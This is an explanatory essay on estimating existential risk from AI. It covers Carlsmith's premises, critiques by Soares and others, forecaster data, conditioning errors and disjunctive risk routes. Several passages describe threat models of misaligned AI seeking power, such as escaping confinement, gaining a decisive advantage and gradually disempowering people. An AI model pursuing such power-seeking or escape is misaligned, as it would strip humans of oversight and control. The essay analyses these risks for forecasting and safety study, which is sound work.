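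Carlsmith thought that three premises were close to the minimum: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and humanity fails to solve it and dies as a result. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these for different reasons, so he rejected the suggestion that he had lengthened the argument artificially. Soares agreed that some arguments really are conjunctive, but objected that Carlsmith's probabilities were far too low and that Carlsmith had treated survival as something humanity could achieve in any one of several ways.

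Carlsmith's reply answers the charge that he padded the argument with extra premises, and a three-premise version is hard to shorten without hiding something. But the reply doesn't address the charge that his probabilities were too close to 50%.

### Bensinger's comment on the draft

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, criticized the total without going through the premises. When Carlsmith posted the draft for comment, Bensinger pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe means a 95% chance that it won't happen, which he considered very confident. He thought the world already looked headed for such a catastrophe unless something surprising intervened, and he asked what a world would have to look like for Carlsmith to give a higher figure. He argued that a long and careful study of a true claim should not end in 94% confidence that it is false (he was allowing for the extra percentage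 point). He therefore suspected a mistake in the methodology, and his first guess was the multiple-stage fallacy.

He saw the answer himself, which is that someone can reasonably study a claim for months and still think it very unlikely if the claim is specific enough, just as nobody expects to draw the magenta ball from an urn that holds balls of seventeen colours. Another commenter likewise said that being 95% sure a specific event will happen is different from being 95% sure it won't, because most events that people can describe in such detail never happen.

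Carlsmith said he was open to 5% being too low, and at times he also thought it too high. His total ranged from 0.1% with optimistic inputs to 40% with pessimistic ones. But he did not think the confidence implied by a low number was much of an argument against it. For example, if Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, you should doubt the next one, even though the world would look the same today if he were about to be right. Carlsmith also gave examples of evidence that would raise his estimate, such as a large body of experts reaching much higher figures with models as good as those used in climate science, or a group of people with a record of correctly predicting this kind of catastrophe decades ahead.

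Bensinger's argument shows that 5% needs a justification, but so do 50% and 95%. If the catastrophe is coming, 5% will turn out to have been a poor forecast, which doesn't help someone who has to choose a number now. Bensinger's question about what evidence would change Carlsmith's mind was fair, and Carlsmith could answer it in detail because he had written down his doubts about each premise.

In the same discussion, Carlsmith expected that people who disagreed strongly with his total would also disagree about the premises, rather than accept his numbers for them and object only to multiplying them.

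### Reviewers and superforecasters

Twelve of the draft's reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The median was just under 3%, with seven estimates below Carlsmith's 5% and five above it. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so they are not a sample of any wider group. But most of them assigned probabilities to the same six premises, and a method that forced everyone towards 1 in 64 would not have produced such a spread.

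The reviews mostly support Carlsmith's prediction. The forecaster Eli Lifland reached 30% by giving at least 75% to every premise except feasibility, to which he gave 65%, as Carlsmith did. Thorstad's estimate was so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment.

The clearest exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he raised the multiple-stage fallacy as one of his worries. His case gives another rough measure of how much of the difference between estimates might be due to the method. His overall estimate was about 13 times Carlsmith's. His probabilities for the premises account for a factor of 8.5, and the remaining factor of 1.5 covers everything else, including catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

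Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Open Philanthropy also paid for this work. The superforecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and made the final updates to their forecasts in May 2023. The table gives the medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
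|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Serious failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less worried about the last three. Their estimates for the first three multiply to 42%, twice his figure, and their estimates for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. A single question about the whole risk would have shown that they were less worried overall, but not that they thought it more likely than he did that dangerous systems would be hard to avoid. Their low total depends heavily on a 5% estimate, so a reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain it.

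Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave as their overall estimate. This could be a sign of the effect Soares described, with the breakdown lowering the answer. But the product of several medians need not match any actual forecaster's estimate, particularly if people who gave high answers to one question also tended to give high answers to others.

The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. This higher figure is hard to compare with the others because it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and uses a different definition of advanced AI.

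Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also thought that the catastrophe premise was largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record carries less weight. If he had kept his own first five estimates and accepted their 40% for that premise, his total would have been 2.2%. Most of the gap between his estimates and theirs comes from the premises about serious failures and disempowerment, for which the superforecasters also had to imagine that most of the bad developments had already happened.

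## Judging later steps as if the earlier ones had not happened

Few careful forecasters ignore the earlier steps altogether, as the tutor did with the surveying student's exams. They are more likely to adjust too little for surprises they have only imagined, which is a subtler form of the conditioning error. Arbital tentatively compares this to the reverse of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious after learning it. Here, people fail to foresee how much learning the outcome would change their minds.

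### Six stages with a common cause

Suppose a candidate has to pass six stages to get a job. There is a 10% chance that she is strong, in which case she has a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise she is weak and has a 40% chance of passing each one. The results are independent once her strength is known. Before the first stage, her chance of passing any given stage is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 45%. Multiplying six of these 45% chances together gives 0.8%.

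The correct answer adds the two ways of passing all six:

0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶ = 5.3% + 0.4% = 5.7%

The first answer was too low by a factor of almost seven. Each pass multiplies the odds that she is strong by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises her chance of passing the next stage.

| Stage | Chance that she is strong, given the earlier passes | Chance of passing this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
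| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 36% | 58% |
| 4 | 56% | 68% |
| 5 | 74% | 77% |
| 6 | 86% | 83% |

If she passes the first four stages, her chance of passing the last two is 64%. A forecaster who ignored the earlier stages would put it at 20%. A forecaster can calculate the 64% before the first stage begins, so it involves no hindsight, unlike the market price that Yudkowsky cited against Silver's estimates for the last two stages.

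In a model like this, multiplying the unconditional probabilities never overestimates the chance of passing all the stages, as long as the strong candidate is at least as likely as the weak one to pass each stage. Engineers have the same problem with nuclear reactors, where one fault can disable several backup systems at once.

Correct conditioning can still give a low total. Nearly all of the 5.7% comes from the one-in-ten chance that the candidate is strong. A forecaster who puts that chance at 1% gets a total of 0.9% without miscalculating, and a critic would have to argue that 1% is too low.

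### When an early step makes a later one less likely

Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of causing a visible disaster. If it does, governments respond strongly, and the chance that people later lose control of a more capable system is 20%. If there is no disaster, governments do little and the chance is 60%. The overall chance of losing control is the average of the two, 40%.

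A forecaster wants to know how likely it is that a disaster happens and people then lose control anyway. If he multiplies 50% by the overall 40%, he gets 20%. The correct answer is 50% × 20%, or 10%, so ignoring the dependence has doubled his estimate. (Losing control without an earlier disaster is a separate path, and he would have to add it to get the total risk.)

Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of two steps gives too low an estimate if the first step makes the second more likely, and too high an estimate if it makes the second less likely. In a longer list, some steps may raise the chances of later ones while others lower them, so the errors can partly cancel.

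A visible disaster may lower the later risk by provoking a response, but it is also evidence that AI systems are hard to control, which raises the estimate. Suppose control is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Suppose also that, without any response, the chance of later losing control is 60% if control is hard and 10% if it is easy, or 35% on average. After a disaster, the chance that control is hard rises to 80%, and the risk without a response rises to 50%.

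Now suppose that a disaster provokes a response that halves the risk. The risk after a disaster is then 25%, still slightly above the new overall figure of 22.5%. If the response cuts the risk by three quarters, the risk after a disaster is 12.5% and the overall figure is about 16%, so a disaster now makes losing control less likely. The two effects cancel when the response cuts the risk by 60%.

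Carlsmith expected a much stronger response to a warning than Soares did, so a critic who points out that two of Carlsmith's steps are connected also has to say how the world would react to the first step.

### Correlations between Carlsmith's reviewers

In 2023, a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that people who make stepwise estimates nearly always underestimate how strongly the steps are correlated. To illustrate this, the writer took the probabilities that reviewers had given to Carlsmith's six premises and checked, for each of the 15 pairs of premises, whether reviewers who gave one a high probability also tended to give the other a high one. Thirteen of the 15 correlations were positive. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

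The writer attributed this to broad assumptions that influence several answers at once. Someone who expects sudden jumps in AI capabilities may think both that alignment is hard and that a takeover is likely to succeed. Someone who thinks incentives usually outweigh caution may expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them.

The writer also told readers to put almost no trust in the calculation. The 15 correlations are not independent, because each premise appears in five of them. The writer left out one anonymous reviewer and filled in five of Soares's six numbers by splitting two probabilities from his shorter estimate into equal parts. With only about a dozen reviewers, one who gives high answers throughout, as Soares did, can make many pairs look correlated. The writer also wondered whether the result would have appeared in the post if it had pointed the other way.

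Even in a larger and cleaner sample, the correlation between people's answers would not measure the conditioning error. Suppose a pessimist gives two steps 80% each, an optimist gives them 20% each, and both consider the steps independent. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but given their beliefs, both are right to multiply, which gives 64% and 4%. Conversely, if everyone gives 50% to each of two steps that always happen together, their answers don't vary, but anyone who multiplies them gets 25% when the correct answer is 50%. Carlsmith had also asked reviewers for conditional probabilities, so their answers could already include any dependence they saw between the premises.

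Suppose a reader who is unsure whom to believe gives 90% credence to Carlsmith's numbers and 10% to Soares's. Soares gave the first four premises more than five times the joint probability that Carlsmith did. If those premises come true, the reader should therefore raise the credence in Soares's numbers from 10% to 37%, and the probability of disempowerment from 46% to 61%. Averaging their numbers at each step with fixed weights of 90% and 10%, then multiplying, gives a total of 7.3%. Averaging their totals gives 11.5%, which is correct for this reader. The lower figure is a conditioning error because the weights stay fixed as premises come true, even though the numbers being averaged are all conditional.

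The LessWrong writer thought this mistake was the main source of trouble, because people usually estimate the risk from AI when somebody else disagrees with them. Each step that happens is then evidence for the other person's whole way of thinking. The writer compared this to an investor who loses money on three different companies on three days in a row. Even if the reasons for the trades were unrelated, the investor should be more hesitant to bet against the market on the fourth day. This adjustment is difficult because the investor has learned to trust the market more but still doesn't know what information its prices reflect.

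The size of the adjustment depends on how much the two sides' probabilities for the step differed. If the feasibility premise came true, the odds would shift towards Soares by a factor of only 1.3, because he and Carlsmith both thought it fairly likely. The alignment premise would shift them by a factor of 2.25.

### The logical-induction argument

The same writer supported the argument with a mathematical result about logical inductors, which are idealised procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and keep revising them. These probabilities work like market prices, and no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from them while risking only a limited amount.

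Take a reasonably fast program that prints an endless list of statements, which are all consistent with each other and with the axioms. Suppose that the first n statements are true. As n grows, the probability that the inductor gives to the next statement approaches 100%:

Pₙ(statement n + 1, given statements 1 to n) → 1

This holds even if no statement on the list can be proved from the others. The proof combines two known theorems. The first is that a logical inductor that takes the printed statements as given is still a logical inductor, for a larger set of axioms that includes them. The second is that a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the output of any fast program that prints only provable statements. In effect, the inductor relies on the program's record, without needing to work out why the statements are true.

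"Logical Induction" gives a formal example of an ideal reasoner that becomes more confident in later steps after supposing that many earlier ones were right. But the theorem describes what happens eventually and sets no limit on how long it takes, so it gives no probability for the sixth step of a six-step list. Two programs could print the same first six statements and then contradict each other on the seventh. The theorem applies to both programs, but the reasoner can't give both seventh statements a probability near 100%.

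The theorem also does not establish how likely the first n statements are to all be true. The probability of the whole list may be tiny even if the later conditional probabilities are close to 100%. The theorem applies equally to a program that prints optimistic predictions, so it gives no reason to expect catastrophe. It supports updating towards whoever turns out to be right, which anyone who accepts conditional probability should already accept.

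### Updating too little on observed evidence

Psychologists have studied under-updating since the 1960s and call it conservatism. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments comparing people's revised probabilities with the answers from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. People usually changed their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. The shortfall didn't depend on the starting probabilities, and it was smaller when each piece of evidence was weaker. People learned more when they were paid for good answers.

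Ward Edwards gave a well-known example in 1968, in *Conservatism in human information processing*. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. People typically put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Their answers would be about right for a draw with only one or two more red chips than blue, instead of four.

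*Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (Phillips, Hays and Edwards, 1966) used a more elaborate task with a simulated radar display. Dots appeared in any of twelve sectors, and people judged which of four possible states was producing them. They could see how likely each state was to put a dot in each sector, so they didn't have to guess how strong the evidence was.

Du Charme (1969) later suggested, in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, that the shortfall may arise because people revise their opinions properly but avoid reporting extreme odds. If so, some of these results reflect probability compression, which is hard to distinguish from the conditioning error using only the reported numbers.

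*The importance of being conservative* argues that caution is often sensible outside the laboratory. Bayes' theorem gives odds that are too extreme if a person treats related pieces of evidence as independent, or unreliable evidence as reliable. For example, the job candidate's results would mean less if the same friendly examiner had marked all six stages. People used to such evidence may stay cautious out of habit in an experiment where every draw really is independent.

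### Imagined evidence and observed evidence

In all these tasks people saw the evidence, whereas a forecaster who conditions on future steps has to imagine it. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff came close to testing this difference in an experiment published in 1977. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants read about the design of several scientific studies. Those who were also told the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to recur if the study were repeated, than those who considered the same results hypothetically.

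Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 608 participants and a small to moderate effect. But Munnich and colleagues found little evidence of the effect in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 students. They suspect they weakened it by asking every participant to explain how the study could have come out differently.

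Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show which group was wrong. People who learn a result may become too confident in it, so those who only imagined it could have been closer to the truth. An experiment has to use questions with known answers to determine which group was more accurate.

In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) compared learning a fact with supposing it, using students at Princeton. In one experiment, participants judged how likely Bill Clinton was to have won a state in the 1992 presidential election. One group first learned that he had won another state, a second group only supposed it, and a third group judged the state on its own. (When he had lost the first state, the question was about losing the second.) The average answers were 64% after learning, 53% after supposing and 51% with no information about another state, so supposing a result barely changed people's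 answers. Clinton won both or lost both states in 60% of the pairs used, so the estimates after supposing were too low and those after learning were slightly high.

Two further experiments used cards that each showed a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. Participants either saw one half of a card or supposed what it showed, then judged the other half. The two groups gave almost the same average answers, but this is weak evidence against the effect. Each question was about a randomly chosen animal or colour, so answers that were too high and too low could cancel out. In both experiments, people who supposed were further from the correct probabilities. They updated too little, with answers closer to 50%, only in the experiment where colour and animal were more strongly linked. In the other, their answers were more extreme than those of people who saw the card. Each group in the three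 experiments had only 20 people.

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) give more direct evidence from a larger online experiment in *Contingent Belief Updating*. They told 450 people how many blue and orange balls were in each of two bags. A computer picked a bag at random and drew a ball from it. One group saw the ball's colour before judging which bag it came from, a second group supposed that it was a particular colour, and a third gave an answer for each colour. Aina and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to the ball, where 1 is the correct weight and 0 means ignoring it.

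| Group | Weight on the evidence | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the colour | 0.76 | 7.2 points |
| Supposed one colour | 0.63 | about 11 points |
| Considered both colours | 0.70 | about 10 points |

Imagining a single colour raised the average error by more than half. Considering both colours removed this extra error when a blue ball favoured one bag as strongly as an orange ball favoured the other, but not when one colour was more informative. The difference between weights of 0.70 and 0.76 could easily be due to chance. The result would have surprised many economists, since only one of the 38 experts surveyed beforehand expected considering both colours in advance to make people less accurate.

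The experiment used only fairly strong evidence. Aina and colleagues cite two recent studies in which people updated too much on weak evidence. A forecaster could likewise update too much on an early step that nearly everyone expected, such as the feasibility of advanced AI, and then give the later steps probabilities that are too high.

Applying these weights to the job candidate shows roughly how large the error could be. Each stage she passes is about as informative as a ball from one of the pairs of bags in the experiment. If the forecaster gives each imagined pass a weight of 0.63, the total is 2.8%, half of the correct 5.7%. With a weight of 0.76 it is 3.7%, so about two thirds of the shortfall would come from ordinary conservatism and the rest from having to imagine the evidence.

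The participants in the experiment knew exactly what was in the bags and had to imagine only one draw at a time. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has to work out the common causes and then imagine several steps in a row. That could make the error much larger, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

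## Treating steps as required when there are other routes

Even when a forecaster conditions every step correctly, the product is only the probability that all the listed steps happen. This may differ from the probability of the outcome, depending on how the steps relate to it.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If the steps together are enough to produce the outcome, the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the outcome's probability. The surveying student's 36.5% chance of passing all three exams was a lower bound because she could also qualify through work experience, which raised her overall chance to about 43%.

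If an outcome requires every step, the product of the steps' conditional probabilities is an upper bound on the outcome's probability. To win a scholarship, a student has to apply, which has a 60% chance, and then get an interview, which has a 50% chance if she applies. The product is 30%, but the panel picks only a third of the people it interviews, so her chance of winning is 10%.

The product is the probability of the outcome only if every step is necessary and the steps together are sufficient. Adding "the panel picks her" to the scholarship list meets both conditions, and the product falls to the correct 10%. If neither condition holds, the product can be too high or too low. Suppose the professional body turned away half of the people who passed all three exams, but admitted one in ten of those who didn't pass them all through work experience. The surveying student's chance of qualifying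 would be about 25%, well below the product of 36.5%.

Carlsmith's six premises are together sufficient for an existential catastrophe, because the last one is that the loss of power is such a catastrophe. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk, as he said. The 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for transformative AI by 2043 would be an upper bound on the risk of an AI catastrophe by then only if a catastrophe required AI that can do nearly all valuable work cheaply. An AI system that was much less general but very good at biological or cyber warfare might be dangerous enough to cause one.

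### Sotala's and Soares's disjunctive arguments

Critics of AI risk arguments have long complained that they depend on a chain of events that must all happen. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied that there are several ways to get through each part of the story, so blocking one of them is not enough. He listed four ways in which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

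- **Hardware overhang:** computers become powerful enough long before anyone knows how to program general intelligence, so the first working program can run in thousands or millions of copies.
- **Speed explosion:** AI systems design faster hardware, run on it, and then design the next generation sooner.
- **Intelligence explosion:** an AI system designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one again.
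- **Gradual shift:** people hand over more and more work to machines because it is cheaper, until AI systems run large parts of society.

Sotala later extended this to the rest of the scenario in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. An AI system might escape, but its makers might also release it, for profit or because they trust it. Sotala (2018) explains in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that it could even stay officially confined and only advise a company, if its advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

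Most of these alternatives fit inside Carlsmith's premises, which don't specify how AI systems gain power or how many of them there are. They are reasons to raise the probability of some of his steps, but they don't show that he left out a route. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar argument about a single step, claiming that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because any one of several advantages, such as speed, would be enough. Sotala's alternatives become omitted routes only when a forecaster words a step too narrowly, for example by requiring the AI system to escape.

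Soares argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that any of several routes could lead to ruin. People had told him that he seemed to think humanity would somehow hit the small target of catastrophe. He answered that survival was the small target, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

He grouped the things that have to go right under three headings. The state of the world must allow someone to use AI to prevent disaster, which probably means one organisation leads by several years or all the leading ones are very cautious. Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it. And the organisation that builds the system must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure. If all of these are necessary, failing at any one is enough for ruin.

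Soares called this a toy model and admitted that some of the conditions can substitute for each other. A good enough technical solution, for example, might make up for a badly run organisation. The probability of ruin could therefore be lower than the probability of failing at least one condition.

A commenter called titotal raised a more serious problem, which is that the argument assumes a rogue AI system would defeat humanity but doesn't list this as a premise. Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass, and that only about a year passed between the first time an AI program beat a professional Go player and the last time a professional beat the best program. That is an argument for the missing premise, though Go is a much narrower contest than a conflict with humanity. Soares's list still needs the premise, no matter how many ways there are to fail.

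Most risks combine conjunctive and disjunctive structures. For example, a disaster may happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith and Soares as examples of the two types of model and calls both types simplifications.

### Omitted routes and excluded risks

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* wrongly omits a route only if that route leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070 through unintended power-seeking and fails at least one of the paper's six premises. The table sorts the main candidates.

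| Route | Premise it can avoid | Part of Carlsmith's target? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deploys a dangerous system by accident, although it doesn't look attractive to deploy | Alignment difficulty | Yes |
| Alignment is easy, but people botch it anyway | Alignment difficulty | Yes |
| Someone builds the system without a strong incentive, perhaps out of curiosity | Incentives | Yes |
| A system that is not advanced, planning and strategically aware seeks power | Feasibility | Yes |
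| People use AI to cause a catastrophe | Serious failures | No |
| Humans gradually lose influence, although no AI system seeks power | Serious failures | No |

Carlsmith mentions all four routes marked "yes", either in the report or in his replies to Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares names accidental deployment as the main omitted route, along with a general category of strange violations of Carlsmith's conditions.

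*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats accidents and misuse as a separate pathway from misaligned goals, because they work differently and depend on different assumptions about what AI can do. The fear that AI will help people create new and very deadly pathogens, for example, could be a good reason to worry about AI, but leaving it out doesn't make an estimate of takeover by misaligned AI too low. Soares also left misuse out of his 90% estimate.

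It is a mistake to quote Carlsmith's 5% as the total risk from AI, because the total also includes the probability of AI catastrophes that have other causes or happen after 2070. Some of Sotala's scenarios, on the other hand, cover disasters that an estimate of existential risk should leave out. He uses "catastrophic" for events that kill at least ten million people, and in one scenario several AI systems do enormous damage before people contain them.

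Gradual loss of influence is harder to classify. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, who spend their wages on what they want. If AI does the work, most of that money goes elsewhere. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and culture. Humans could permanently lose control this way even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

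Carlsmith's estimate doesn't cover this version because it doesn't require any AI system to seek power. The estimate would cover a slow takeover by systems that do, and Carlsmith notes that such systems might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but no longer direct the economy. They would count this as an enormous loss of human potential, but an estimate of extinction risk wouldn't include it.

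Researchers disagree about how likely the gradual route is. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also argues that smaller disruptions could add up to an existential catastrophe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and so leave out people who notice what is happening and organise against it.

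Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this argument, since they expect the companies that benefit from AI to gain influence over the institutions that might resist. Jedlička is right that resistance should lower the estimate, but he gives no figure. He also argues that events are unlikely to unfold exactly as these accounts describe. That is true of almost any detailed scenario, and people could still slowly lose their influence in some other way.

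### How much the missing routes add

The number of missing routes matters less than how likely they are. A useful way to think about this is to ask what share of the outcome's probability passes through the listed steps. If the steps are sufficient,

P(outcome) = P(all steps) / P(all steps given the outcome)

Under the original admission rules, the surveying student passes all three exams in about 85% of the cases where she qualifies. Dividing 36.5% by 0.85 gives the correct 43%.

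Carlsmith allowed one or two percentage points for omitted routes, which implies that between 72% and 84% of the probability of the catastrophe he estimated comes from scenarios in which all six premises hold. In his replies to Soares, he said that nearly any story of this kind involves $1 trillion in damage, human disempowerment and a catastrophic result, and that his feasibility premise was almost required. He thought the premises most likely to fail in a catastrophe were those on incentives and alignment, but he did not believe such cases accounted for anything near half of the risk.

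We can test how plausible this is with Carlsmith's own numbers. He gave a 13% chance that dangerous AI is feasible but the incentives to build it are weak, and a 31% chance that the incentives are strong but alignment is not especially difficult. These cases total 44%. They would add one or two points to his estimate of catastrophe if the risk within them were between 2% and 5%, and would double it if the risk were about 12%. His figure when the first three premises all hold is 25%, so a critic who thinks the estimate should double would need to argue that the risk is still about half as high when one of these two premises fails. That might be defensible for someone who expects a lot of carelessness, but Carlsmith said he would feel much less worried if he learned that any premise was false.

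Omitted routes can't explain much of his disagreement with Soares. For them alone to raise 5.1% to 77%, about 93% of the probability of catastrophe would have to come from scenarios where at least one premise is false. But Soares also reached 77% by multiplying premises, and he thought other routes would raise it further.

The LessWrong writer who examined the correlations between Carlsmith's reviewers also thought that people make too much of omitted routes, and that dependence between the steps is a much bigger problem. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the product of their probabilities covers only the one in which all five are true. But the writer thought that the other 31 added little to the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe usually implies that the premises were true. The writer made an exception for alignment difficulty, because humanity might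 lose control to a large network of AI systems that were each aligned, which resembles the gradual route.

The available numbers support this view for the outcome Carlsmith estimates. His allowance for omitted routes raises his total by at most two fifths, whereas adopting Soares's numbers for the four premises where Carlsmith could most easily be accused of underestimating dependence would more than quadruple it. Both figures rest on personal judgments, and Carlsmith may have missed some routes, as engineers sometimes do when drawing up fault trees. The comparison is also of little use for judging a broader p(doom), which may include misuse and gradual loss of influence.

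### Counting too many routes

A forecaster can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to catastrophe, giving each a modest probability and adding them up. The total will be too high if the individual probabilities are too high, or if the routes overlap and the forecaster counts some futures more than once. People rarely do this with explicit numbers. More often they call the case for catastrophe disjunctive and imply that the total must be large.

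Sotala describes four routes to a decisive advantage and stresses that they are not mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities can count the same future more than once. If each route occurs in 10 of 100 equally likely futures, adding the four gives 40%. But suppose that in five of these futures a hardware overhang sets off a speed explosion, which then sets off an intelligence explosion, and that there is no other overlap. The sum counts each of those five futures three times, which is ten too many, so the probability that at least one route occurs is 30%.

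Suppose the evidence supports only 4% for each route, but the forecaster writes 10% because 4% sounds overconfident. If the routes overlap in the same proportion as before, two futures in 100 contain all three explosive routes. Adding up the routes gives 16%, but this counts those two futures three times each, so the right answer is 12%. The forecaster's 40% is more than three times that. Each route also has steps of its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of gradual loss of control in which AI has to become capable, spread widely, displace people from paid work and leave them unable to afford what they need to survive. Someone who gives that route 10% because it sounds possible may be overlooking how much has to happen.

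To avoid double counting, a forecaster can take the routes in order and count each one only in futures where none of the earlier ones has happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does this by splitting existential outcomes into those with a specified catastrophe and those without one, so each future is counted once. The causes can still interact. For example, a catastrophe might speed up a gradual loss of control, and that future would count only among those with a catastrophe.

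Dependence affects the two kinds of estimate in opposite ways. If AI is hard to control, every route becomes more likely, so the routes tend to happen in the same futures. For given probabilities of the individual routes, this lowers the chance that at least one happens. With four routes at 10% each, that chance is 34% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together. A critic who says that Carlsmith underestimated the dependence between his steps should therefore check for the same mistake in any list of routes to catastrophe.

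Soares accepted that this applies to his own argument. He agreed that the conditions for survival are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the conditions' separate probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent enough to meet every condition, the chance of survival is at least 10%, no matter how many conditions he lists. He thought humanity was unlikely to become that competent, again citing the response to the coronavirus pandemic. His estimate of over 90% therefore depends much more on that judgment than on the number of conditions.

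## Middling probabilities and the effect of adding steps

A forecaster can condition every step properly, leave out no route, and still get a total that is too low because the probabilities given to the steps are too close to the middle of the scale. The error may be too small to notice on any one step, but multiplying compounds it. Yudkowsky claimed in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that, with enough stages, this bias can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero, even if the sceptic lets the reader choose the numbers.

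### Splitting a step

Suppose the surveying student's law exam consists of a morning paper and an afternoon paper, and she has to pass both. The tutor gave her a 50% chance of passing the exam. If he gives both papers the same probability, it has to be about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The probability for the afternoon paper is her chance of passing it if she passes the morning one. In general, if a step with probability p is divided into n equally likely parts, each part needs a probability of p^(1/n). The parts can also have different probabilities. If he gives the morning paper 60%, he has to give the afternoon paper about 83%.

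A tutor who gives a student a 50% chance of passing each of two papers, and multiplies, lowers the estimate that she will pass both to 25% without learning anything new about her. The table shows how quickly the total falls as steps are added, and how probable each step would have to be for the total to stay at 50%.

| Steps | All at 50% | All at 70% | All at 90% | Needed per step for a total of 50% |
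|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 81% | 71% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 73% | 79% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 24% | 66% | 84% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 12% | 53% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 93% |

Someone who thinks an event is 50% likely and divides it into six equally likely steps has to give each step a probability of 89%. If 89% seems too confident and they write 80% instead, their estimate for the whole event falls to 26%.

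Forecasters can use this to test themselves. They estimate a step, put the number aside, divide the step in two, estimate both parts and multiply. If the answers differ, at least one of the numbers is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The tutor's 25% may be an improvement on 50% if the tutor had forgotten that the afternoon paper covers a subject the student has never studied. A fall is more suspicious if the parts bring up no new reason for doubt, especially if the total falls by a similar amount however the forecaster divides the step. Soares ran a rough version of the test on himself when he went from three premises to six and his estimate fell by a tenth.

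### Judging a whole chain at once

Experiments on compound events seem at first to contradict the charge, because people usually overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 48%. They also preferred the 50% bet to one with a 52% chance of winning, which paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red.

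Paul Slovic had already tried something close to the splitting test in 1969. He offered people a bet on a single event and a bet on four events, with the four probabilities set so that both bets had the same overall chance of winning. People were much more willing to play the four-event bet.

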